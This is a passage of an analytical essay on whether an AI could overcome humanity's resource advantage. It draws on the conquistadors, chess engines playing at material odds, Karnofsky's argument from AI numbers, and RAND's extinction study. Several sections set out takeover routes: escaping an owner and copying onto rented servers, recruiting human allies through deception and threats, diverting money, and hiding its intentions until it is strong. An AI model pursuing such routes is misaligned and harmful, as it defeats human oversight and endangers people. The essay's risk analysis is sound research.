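Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases that killed native people in the Americas in enormous numbers. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro did and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in about 1526. The struggle over the succession became the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

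Kokotajlo answered that disease could not explain Afonso's success, because no epidemic helped the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. In Mexico, smallpox arrived only after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage and won important allies, and it struck those allies as well as the Aztecs. Kokotajlo also argued that if a force defeated an opponent 10,000 times its size after disease had removed 90 percent of that opponent's strength, it would still have defeated the equivalent of an opponent 1,000 times its size.

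Barnett answered that strength does not fall in proportion to population. A society that loses nine-tenths of its people may also lose its chain of command and its harvests, and with them nearly all its ability to resist. Kokotajlo thought the death toll at the time was closer to half, and he doubted that the Black Death had let small bands of adventurers take over European states. He added a caveat limiting his essay's claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

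The timing of the smallpox epidemic supports Kokotajlo's account of how Cortés gained a foothold in Mexico, but gives less support to his account of how Cortés won. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, between the Spaniards' flight from Tenochtitlan and their return. Kokotajlo also suggests that disease may later have helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region. In Peru, the epidemic caused the division that let Pizarro in. Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, but he captured ports and did not overthrow an empire. He also had ships that no others in the region could beat, according to the same military historian. So in none of the three cases did a small force overthrow an empire without the help of disease.

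### Expeditions that failed and defenders who adapted

Readers might suspect that an essay about three successful conquerors leaves out those who failed. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his conclusion. He argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there was no third one for the Spaniards to fail to conquer. He also predicted, based on Cortés and Pizarro, that there would be similar stories from the same period, and he found Afonso by looking for one. But someone who looks for similar stories will find other successes, not failures. When an audience member asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes. The same thing nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

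*The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)* describes several failures by the men who had conquered Mexico. Cortés marched to Honduras to subdue a rebellious lieutenant and lost many of his soldiers in a campaign of nearly two years. When he returned in 1526, others were governing Mexico. In 1541 he joined an attack on Algiers and nearly died in a shipwreck before the commanders called off the siege. That same year Pedro de Alvarado, his former deputy in Mexico, failed to take a hilltop from native rebels and died after his horse fell during the retreat. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, lost to him despite having more men and coming from the same military tradition.

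Without a count of all such expeditions, nobody can say how often a force like Cortés's would win. A low success rate would be only partly reassuring about AI. If many AIs could each try to gain dominance, people would have to stop every attempt, because a single success might be permanent. But each failed attempt would warn the defenders and give them a chance to prepare.

Defenders in the Americas did adapt to Spanish guns and horses. SuperSummary notes that native people obtained guns soon after the Spaniards introduced them and used them to defend themselves. Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay observed that Inca forces won more open battles once they were used to horses. The Inca adapted too late, because by then the Spaniards held the capital and commanded many local troops.

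Japan in the 1850s had more warning. According to a later comment on the essay, the Dutch had told the Japanese government about Commodore Matthew Perry's American fleet before it arrived, and the country's real ruler stayed well away from the visitors. Japan then modernized its army and economy along Western lines and was never conquered in that period. The comparison is imperfect because Perry came to open the country to Americans, not to conquer it, but it suggests that news of what outsiders have done elsewhere can be very useful.

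### The Aztecs and the gun

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the Aztecs to make a different point in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue, as Yudkowsky does with his air conditioner example, that a superintelligence would use technology people did not know was possible. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes their comparison: "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns." According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, they describe a gun as an Aztec warrior might have seen it, a stick that kills the person it points at.

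Kokotajlo argues that a modest advantage can be enough, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advantage so large that its victims could not understand it. The conquest of Mexico fits the second idea poorly. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, and they fought mostly with swords, whose purpose any Aztec could see. Moctezuma and Atahualpa did not foresee that a visitor would take his host hostage, but both could have understood that plan if someone had warned them.

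Critics of the book mostly object to what it leaves out. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, says that it does not explain why safeguards would inevitably fail or why an AI would necessarily kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that it offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. They also reject its sharp line between AIs too weak to resist people and AIs too strong to stop. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage in which people can find and correct problems.

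*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, whose author has a background in national security, also argues from military history that even combatants with vast advantages sometimes lose through bad luck or unexpected events. Cortés was defeated in 1520, for example, but returned within a year with a much larger army. A period in which the attacker can still lose therefore helps the defenders only if they use it to defeat the attacker for good or to become much stronger.

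Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points instead to the power gap, since governments and large companies would not want to give up the power they have. The physicists and codebreakers who helped the Allies win the Second World War gained little political power, because the governments that employed them controlled the resources. The conquistadors' careers ended similarly. Cortés asked to become viceroy of Mexico, and the Spanish king refused. The empires still fell, but most of the lasting power went to the Spanish state.

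### What carries over to AI

The conquerors' use of divisions among the defenders is the part of the story that transfers best to AI. Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a "diplomatic process" of persuading people to obey. The attacker offers them a leader whom they expect others to follow too, and defeats rival leaders one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the attacker only needs to be stronger than the next opponent with those allies' help, rather than stronger than all its opponents combined.

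Outsiders need inside help to do this. Cortés depended on La Malinche, an enslaved woman who spoke Mayan and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. She interpreted for him, explained the region's politics and warned him of an attack at Cholula. An AI could likewise advise one human faction against another. In Kokotajlo's version, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

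In the written discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader compared conquest to an epidemic. Once an advantage passes some threshold, how far conquest spreads may depend more on the number of people within reach than on the size of the advantage. Another reader asked why, in that case, no empire had ever covered the world. Kokotajlo answered that communication and loyalty become harder to maintain as an empire grows. A third reader estimated that large premodern empires reached a limit of around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire grew to about 110 million but split within a generation. AI copies that communicated instantly and shared aims might escape these limits. Still, the conquistadors took only regions of the world, so their success falls well short of dominance.

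Other parts of the comparison apply poorly to AI. The Spaniards were immune to diseases that killed their opponents, and an AI would have a similar advantage only if it could start a pandemic. The Spaniards could live off the land and collect the tribute that had gone to local rulers, whereas an AI needs electricity and computers that its opponents largely control. The Spaniards could also threaten their opponents with reinforcements from a powerful kingdom overseas. The Aztecs could not examine Cortés before he landed, while AI developers can test a system for months before releasing it.

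Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he arrived. A language model would have one advantage over him, because it is trained on what people have written about their governments, weapons and quarrels.

It is harder to establish how much skill contributed to the conquests, because nobody can repeat the events of 1519 with a worse commander, or with the same commander and no allies.

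## How large a disadvantage in resources can superior skill overcome?

Unlike a historical conquest, a chess game can be repeated. Players can keep one side's skill fixed, remove some of its pieces and play from the same position hundreds of times. When players of very different strength meet, the stronger one sometimes gives odds by starting without certain pieces, such as the queen in "queen odds". Chess programs, or engines, are now so strong that they easily beat people on equal terms. In an odds game, the engine is far more capable but the person has more resources, as people would at first against a hostile AI.

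### How Elo ratings measure skill

An Elo rating is a measure of playing strength in which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a player rated d points lower than the opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equally rated players each expect half a point per game. A player rated 200 points lower than the opponent expects 0.24 points, and one rated 400 points lower expects 0.09. A player rated 700 points lower expects about 0.017, or one point in every 57 games. International masters are typically rated about 2400 and grandmasters 2500 or more. The highest human rating ever reached is 2882. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the engine Stockfish a rating of 3700.

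The formula is only a rough guide when the gap is very large. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) presents the statistician Jeff Sonas's count of 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. FIDE, the international chess federation, expects a player to score 100 percent against someone rated 750 points lower, but the stronger players in these games scored 96.5 percent. A prediction that an amateur would beat an engine once in a million games therefore means little more than "almost never".

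### An amateur with an extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared people fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight, because the amateur can't expect to win. In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested this argument in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by asking how many extra pieces the amateur would need to win. titotal was rated about 1100 and the chess engine Stockfish 14 was rated 3549, so titotal could expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games with equal pieces.

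The blogger titotal lost only one game in ten against the chess engine Stockfish when it played without its queen. Titotal's method was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Players commonly count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30 percent. Exchanging all the bishops and knights raises the advantage to 50 percent, at 27 points to 18, and leaves Stockfish fewer pieces with which to set traps.

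Smaller handicaps were much harder to win with. When Stockfish was missing both bishops, the two sides won about equally often. When it was missing a rook, the blogger lost some 20 games before getting a draw and played about 30 more before winning one, a win rate of about 2 percent. Stockfish won every game when it was missing only a knight. A rook is nominally worth almost as much as two bishops, but it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. The blogger therefore had hardly any usable advantage in the opening, and had lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook came into play.

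titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources is always too great to overcome, however intelligent the weaker side may be. If so, a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a much more intelligent one that has far fewer resources. The experiment could not show how large the real-world equivalent of an extra queen would be. The blogger thought it would have to be far more than 30 percent more people, since human generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered.

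At least in chess, some handicaps are too large for any level of skill to overcome, since no engine can win with only a king. But the experiment's estimate of how large a handicap skill can overcome was far too low.

### Why a different engine gave a different answer

Readers who commented on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* pointed out that Stockfish is poorly suited to playing from behind, because its developers built it for games that start level. It chooses the move that works best against the strongest possible reply, so it will not play a slightly inferior move that a weak opponent would probably answer wrongly. One reader described endgames that Stockfish was losing, in which its king flees across the board to delay checkmate. This makes the win easier for a person who doesn't know how to force it, because the king is no longer there to help the defense.

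When strong human players are behind, they complicate the position, refuse exchanges and wait for mistakes. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura deliberately gave up his queen in every game of an online series and still reached a rating of 2500 on Chess.com, the level of many masters. The short games helped him. Several readers therefore saw the Stockfish result as a lower bound on what skill could achieve, and one suggested using the enormous records of online human games to build an engine that exploits human weaknesses.

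The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have since done much the same. They began with a setting called contempt, which adjusts the engine's choices for a weaker opponent. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that the engine's rapid-chess rating at queen odds was about 1800 on the website Lichess. The ordinary neural networks performed badly when several pieces were missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, they were especially poor without bishops and evaluated some positions as if the bishops were still there.

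The developers then trained networks specifically for odds. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds versions of Leela, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games, starting from a network that already played well. Another developer explains in the same discussion that the network being trained always starts without a piece and plays against a network that imitates humans, and the two never swap colors. The new network therefore learns both how to play with fewer pieces and which moves people are likely to miss.

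A change in how the engine searches future moves made it stronger still. According to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), the longer an engine searches in the usual way, the more good replies it finds for its opponent, including some that a weaker player would never see. It therefore rejects risky moves that would have worked. Joshi's method searches the engine's own moves as usual but limits the analysis of the opponent's replies. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes the proportions in which it has examined the possible replies and samples them in those proportions from then on. This keeps a natural-looking mistake in the calculation even if deeper analysis would rule it out.

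Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The usual search won 23 percent of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35 percent at 800, and only 25 percent at 20,000. The new search won 37, 58 and 82 percent at the same three settings. The usual search did worse beyond 800 positions because it used the extra computing power to plan against the wrong kind of opponent. Against people online, the new search added about 150 Elo points to the engine's rating.

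Playing this way leaves a player open to exploitation. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains why with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time. Someone who notices that an opponent favors rock can do better by playing paper more often, but then becomes vulnerable to scissors. Leela likewise retreats pieces to avoid exchanges and aims for unusual pawn structures that few people have practiced. An opponent as strong as Leela could punish some of these moves.

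Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, replies that a player who is behind in material is right to avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The same reasoning supports the blogger's strategy of exchanging pieces when ahead.

### What Leela can now give away

At knight odds, Leela can beat grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman in which Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Another engine, Komodo Dragon, had the best earlier result at that handicap and time limit, winning only 3 of 21 games in three matches against grandmasters. In 2025, Leela beat Nakamura at both knight odds and rook odds in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.

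The most demanding test took place in Jerusalem on November 29, 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against players rated from 1900 to 2463, including two international masters. The players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Even without the rook, it performed at the level of a player rated 2321, against opponents whose average rating was 2166.

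No one won with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with an accuracy as high as 90 to 92 percent. Lichess calculates accuracy by checking a player's moves with Stockfish. The 97 percent figure comes from only five wins, and anyone who keeps a winning position from start to finish will score high almost by definition. The losses are more informative, and Leela Chess Zero attributes them mostly to deep complications rather than obvious blunders. Leela reduced the deficit gradually until one serious error made the game close. The five winners simplified into endgames they could win.

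In 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela, which played without its queen while its opponent played without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, when players had three minutes each. Kaufman then added an extra second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games under the new limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, scored more than half the points, winning 20 to 14. The next best was Felix Xie, an international master, who lost 32 to 25.

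| Handicap | Human players | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Jerusalem field, 2025 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Queen for knight | Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

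Ratings from different sources are hard to compare. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the same games gave Leela a performance of about 2614 on FIDE's classical scale, 2860 on the Lichess blitz scale and 3036 on the Chess.com blitz scale. Even so, the change since 2023 is plain. A player rated about 1100 beat Stockfish easily at queen odds. In March 2025, Kaufman estimated that an international master rated 2400 should narrowly beat Leela at queen odds in five-minute games with three extra seconds per move, while a master rated 2300 should narrowly lose. A reader quoted his estimate in the discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*

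### What makes a handicap large enough

Xiong's victory supports the blogger's main conclusion that even one of the most skillful players ever built loses to some people when it starts far enough behind. How far depends on how much information the engine has about its opponent, the time available and the skill of the side with more pieces, so nobody can work it out from the handicap alone.

Much of Leela's improvement came from a better model of human play. It was already far better than any person at ordinary chess in 2023, when queen odds still looked like more than enough to protect an amateur. A power gap that safely contains an AI with a poor understanding of people might therefore fail against one that reasons no better in general but has learned how people respond under pressure. People can also learn to play better against the AI. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of the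 challenge and credited his later success partly to playing many one-minute games against Leela at full queen odds.

Leela can overcome a larger material disadvantage when its human opponents have less time to think. When it gave rook odds in blitz to grandmasters in the world's top 50, it performed at a level of 2909, compared with 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero estimates that the people played about 600 points worse in blitz, slightly more than the usual estimate of 500 for ordinary chess. Leela moved quickly in Jerusalem as well, so the extra time went to the people. At age 78, Kaufman generally loses to Leela at queen odds in blitz and wins in slower games. One participant in *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026) objects that blitz proves nothing because strong players make simple errors in it. That is a fair objection to using blitz to measure how well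 people understand chess, but a hostile AI might also try to force hurried decisions.

Resources also help less when their owner lacks the skill to use them. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a player near international-master level, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. By the Elo formula, a 1,000-point gain would raise a player's expected score against a much stronger opponent from 0.3 percent to 50 percent. The knight makes little difference to a child, who will soon lose a piece by accident. Similarly, governments that own most of the world's weapons and computers would benefit little from them if they couldn't tell which ones an attacker had compromised.

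A draw is worth only half a point in chess, but it would be a success for people trying to contain an AI. In Jerusalem, people avoided defeat in 13 of the 31 games at rook odds. Players in the 2026 challenge could draw fairly easily, because Leela would usually allow a repetition of moves when it was far behind, but few wanted to, since a draw did little to help them win the prize. Defenders who only need to prevent dominance can be more cautious than players who need to win. However, they would have to stay cautious for much longer, because no rule would end the contest after the same position had occurred three times.

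### Where the comparison breaks down

Some readers of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* thought we could learn essentially nothing from chess about a conflict with an AI. Another reader replied that the experiment could have come out differently. If Stockfish had kept winning with almost no pieces, that would have been some reason to think resources matter little. This seems right. The games are evidence about how skill, knowledge of the opponent, time and resources interact, but we can't use them to calculate how large an army a given advantage in intelligence could overcome.

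A new AI could start with a much larger handicap than a chess player who gives up a queen, which favors people. The extra queen gives the opponent 30 percent more material, whereas a new AI might own nothing. If people found it early, it might face the world's armed forces while still depending on people for electricity and computers. titotal writes that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile". A reader objected that finding a deceptive AI early is itself a battle of wits. In chess, both players can see every piece and know that a game has begun. Secrecy favors the AI, because people cannot use their larger resources against an opponent they haven't noticed.

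People can also change sides, unlike chess pieces. An AI might recruit some of the people who were supposed to resist it, as Cortés recruited the Aztecs' enemies, and each recruit would shift resources from its opponents to the AI. Recruitment favors whichever side is more persuasive or has more to offer. People start with more money and legal authority to offer, but they are also more divided. No one directs all of humanity the way the person playing Leela directs all their pieces. This division favors the AI as long as its copies cooperate.

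Chess players also can't add to their material, except by moving a pawn to the far end of the board, where it becomes a stronger piece. In the real world, both sides can add to their resources, for example by building factories. This favors the AI only if its resources grow faster than everyone else's and, as in Grace's example of Charlotte and David, nobody stops it first.

Chess players take turns, so an engine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for the person to move. One reader of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* pointed out that in the real world, an AI could act many times before people responded. This advantage would help the AI much more in hacking or persuasion than in building or transport.

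People competing with an advanced AI could use AI tools of their own, which the rules of chess forbid. The organizers in Jerusalem didn't let anyone consult an engine, because a master with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would be much harder to beat. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, much as Grace does, that an AI with its own long-term plans would be competing with people who use AI tools, for example to write secure software. Access to these tools favors people if the tools are reliable and good enough to matter.

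Barak and Edelman also expect unpredictability to limit what a brilliant strategist can achieve. A chess engine can calculate a long sequence of moves because the rules fix what each move does, but companies and countries, like the weather, can't be forecast far ahead. Some of the readers who discussed the blogger's experiment argued instead that the real world offers so many more possible actions than chess that people must be choosing among them very badly, and that a small advantage in intelligence could be decisive. Both effects could be real. Unpredictability helps people against a plan with many steps that all have to succeed, and it helps the side with more resources, which can survive more bad luck. An AI looking for a single weakness that nobody has thought to defend would benefit from the large number of possible actions.

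Having strengths that an AI lacks doesn't necessarily keep people safe from it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position that a beginner can recognize as a draw, although Stockfish evaluates it as winning for the side with more pieces. Stockfish still beats everyone because such positions are rare and people can seldom force them. Defenders would benefit from an AI's blind spots only if they could steer the conflict toward those weaknesses.

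The difficulty of practicing a takeover favors people, at least at first. The odds versions of Leela had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025, and losing had no consequences for them. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers, but it could hardly rehearse a full takeover against real governments without alerting them.

An AI has the advantage of choosing when a conflict starts, as long as its intentions stay hidden. Leela has to begin each game a piece down, whereas an AI could put off open conflict until it had more resources. People can prevent this only by discovering the AI's intentions while it is still weak and acting on what they find.

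## How could an AI without a body, money or an army gain power?

When a new AI appears, people own the world's money, machines and weapons. This advantage protects them, but it could shrink if AIs multiply, earn money or win human allies, or if people hand them control of machines and institutions.

### The argument from numbers

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs about as capable as people could defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. Many accounts of AI takeover depend instead on a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody else can understand.

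His estimate of their number rests on the difference between training an AI and running it. Training gives a model its abilities, and it takes far more computing than running one copy of the finished model. When training ends, the developer still has the computers and can use them to run copies:

years of work by one copy = operations used in training / (operations per second to run one copy × seconds in a year)

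Karnofsky assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same machines.

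Karnofsky took both figures from the range of estimates in a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. He says Cotra's central estimates would give an even larger population. But the result depends entirely on the ratio between the computing used for training and the computing needed to run each copy. If training took a thousandth as much computing and running each copy took the same amount, the formula would give about 300,000 copies, closer to the staff of a large company than to the population of a large country.

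The chips now on order allow a more direct estimate of how many AI agents could run at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate the number of AI chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, because this component currently limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They then multiply the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding assistants.

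Using the most capable current models, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a person with a 40-hour job, so that is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents based on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth in the capacity to run agents with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing power.

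The world may therefore have enough chips for an AI population like Karnofsky's by the end of 2027, although delays in building data centers could postpone their use. But Karnofsky's copies all run on one developer's computers and can do almost any job a person could do remotely. Li and Bye's agents would use all the AI chips the world makes in three years, work for many competing companies, and do work of varying quality.

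### What a large population could do

Large numbers of AIs help most with work that divides into many separate tasks. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel will be dramatically more capable than the agents in them. This objection doesn't defeat Karnofsky's argument, which assumes only human-level ability. A hundred million competent programmers would be a formidable force even if they never had an idea beyond the reach of one brilliant programmer, though somebody would still have to organize them.

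Inexperience may also hold an AI back. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the Oxford researcher compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright university graduate. The AI might have more raw intelligence than anyone alive and still lack practical experience, relationships and other people's trust. Ord thinks it could need from six months to 20 years to become competent at senior jobs, depending on the job. Copies could shorten the delay by pooling what each learns, but they could not learn from events that haven't happened yet, such as the next financial crisis.

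Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects much less delay. Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that he sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with or controlling it.

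Ord and Christiano disagree about how much an AI can learn without first-hand experience of the outside world. Ord's examples, running Apple or being a partner in a law firm, are jobs that depend heavily on trust and knowledge of a particular culture. An AI would need similar experience to take over by winning the loyalty of officials and generals. It would need much less to take over by breaking into computers, because it can practice programming inside a data center and immediately see whether its program works.

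### Earning money and winning allies

Karnofsky suggests that each AI might have the skills of a highly paid worker, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader. A large population of these AIs could build their own economy, at least as big as the human one. The AIs' owners would normally collect the earnings, so a hostile AI would have to divert money or find people willing to hold it for the AI.

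A large population of AIs would also drive down the price of their labor. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the new computing power did paid work at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But even if the leading developers' revenues kept growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye therefore think there might be a glut of agents. An AI trying to earn money on the side would then compete with millions of equally skilled agents and make little more than the cost of its computing. Karnofsky's argument requires AIs to be both extremely numerous and highly paid, which is possible only if demand for their work grows about as fast as their numbers.

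Human allies could sign leases, buy land and rent computers for an AI that cannot easily do so itself, and to the authorities the result may look like an ordinary business. Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit allies through deception, threats and sincere promises of better treatment after a takeover. Deceiving people from afar has become easier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, American adults can identify images from recent AI models only 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 71 percent for early versions of the image generator Midjourney.

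But fooling a stranger with a picture is much easier than keeping a conspiracy going for years. Each new ally can report the AI or make a mistake that exposes it. Allies who don't know who they work for are less likely to report it, but they also have no reason to take large risks for it.

### Receiving control from the owners

An AI may not need to steal or recruit to gain power. Karnofsky expects that, by default, people will do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Companies would use AIs in high-level decisions and let them operate cars and robots. The AIs would mostly behave well, so people would give them more responsibility.

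He also considers a world in which people are more cautious and let human-level AI use only a tiny share of the available computers, which he describes, in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI that escaped its owner's control could copy itself onto a few servers, find some human allies and use the money it made to rent more computers, for which it would have little competition. A limit on the use of AI therefore offers less protection if anyone can still rent a large amount of computing power without saying what it is for.

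The AI needs to escape only in the cautious world. In late 2026 AI companies are selling the work of as many agents as they can, so Karnofsky's default is the more relevant case. At first, an owner who gives an AI access to a bank account or a factory can usually take it back. Doing so gets harder as the owner forgets how to do the work without the AI, or comes to rely on other AIs to check its work.

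### Electricity, chips and repair

The obvious response to a rebellious AI is to turn off its computers. AIs run in large buildings that need continuous electricity, and people make the chips, maintain the power lines and replace the parts that fail. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. The two governments could shut most of it down if they agreed to, but this would do enormous damage to their own economies.

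Karnofsky accepts that this makes a takeover harder. He argues that AIs would look for a "headquarters" where they could safely run computers and build equipment. It might officially belong to a human ally, or it might be a company's own data center, if the AIs there could appear to be working for the company. Once the AIs had enough weapons and allies, people might hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

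Karnofsky thinks a modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs. Li and Bye's figures are evidence against this for now. A hidden site with a thousandth of all the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run about 33,000 to 167,000 of the best current agents, or 1.9 million cheaper ones. That would be a dangerous organization, but tiny compared with the population of AIs working for people. Its AIs would therefore need help from many AIs outside it, and it is uncertain whether AIs with different owners would cooperate. More efficient models would let a small site run more agents, but they would let everyone else run more too.

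If people discovered the AIs' headquarters, they could also cut off its supplies. A small country can grow its own food, but a data center without new spare parts slowly loses computing power. To be independent, AIs would have to control mines, power stations, chip factories and the machines that make chipmaking equipment, along with enough robots to keep everything running.

There are far too few robots to replace the human workforce. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024, while Karnofsky estimates that there are 5 billion people of working age. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a few movements in a factory designed around them, and they can't climb a pylon or repair another robot. Better AI could make existing robots more capable, and AIs might design better robots. But factories would still have to build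 them in huge numbers, and human workers would have to run most of those factories at first.

This dependence gives an AI a strong reason to keep people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. The conquistadors ruled the farmers and laborers they depended on. An AI that controlled governments, or could credibly threaten them, might get its electricity and spare parts from people who couldn't refuse. Physical dependence keeps an AI from dominance only if people can refuse to work as a group and survive doing so.

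### What a physical defeat would take

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, has looked for ways an AI could kill every human being, an even harder task than dominance. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes working on this with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then considered nuclear war, disease and climate change as possible means.

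Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer's team expects that some people would survive and could rebuild the population. People are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

Disease is a more plausible threat, but killing the last survivors would be very difficult. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them some other way. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to have them made on an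 industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

The team concluded that an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer calls this immensely challenging but possible, and thinks someone could build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

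Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects to the skeptical tone of these findings and notes that many leading AI researchers warn of human extinction. Their warnings are a reason to take the question seriously, but they aren't evidence of an error in RAND's analysis. A more serious limitation is that the analysis covers three known dangers, so it can't rule out methods nobody has thought of, which those who fear superintelligence expect it to find.

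Dominance also requires different things from extinction. An AI seeking dominance wouldn't have to find every isolated village, and it could leave society intact. It therefore wouldn't need the ability to survive society's collapse, which is probably the hardest of RAND's four requirements for an AI that depends on human workers. It would still need human help and control of physical systems, and to stay in power it would have to withstand every later attack. RAND's findings are good evidence that AI would struggle to kill everyone in the near future, but much weaker evidence about whether it could rule.

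### Acting early or waiting

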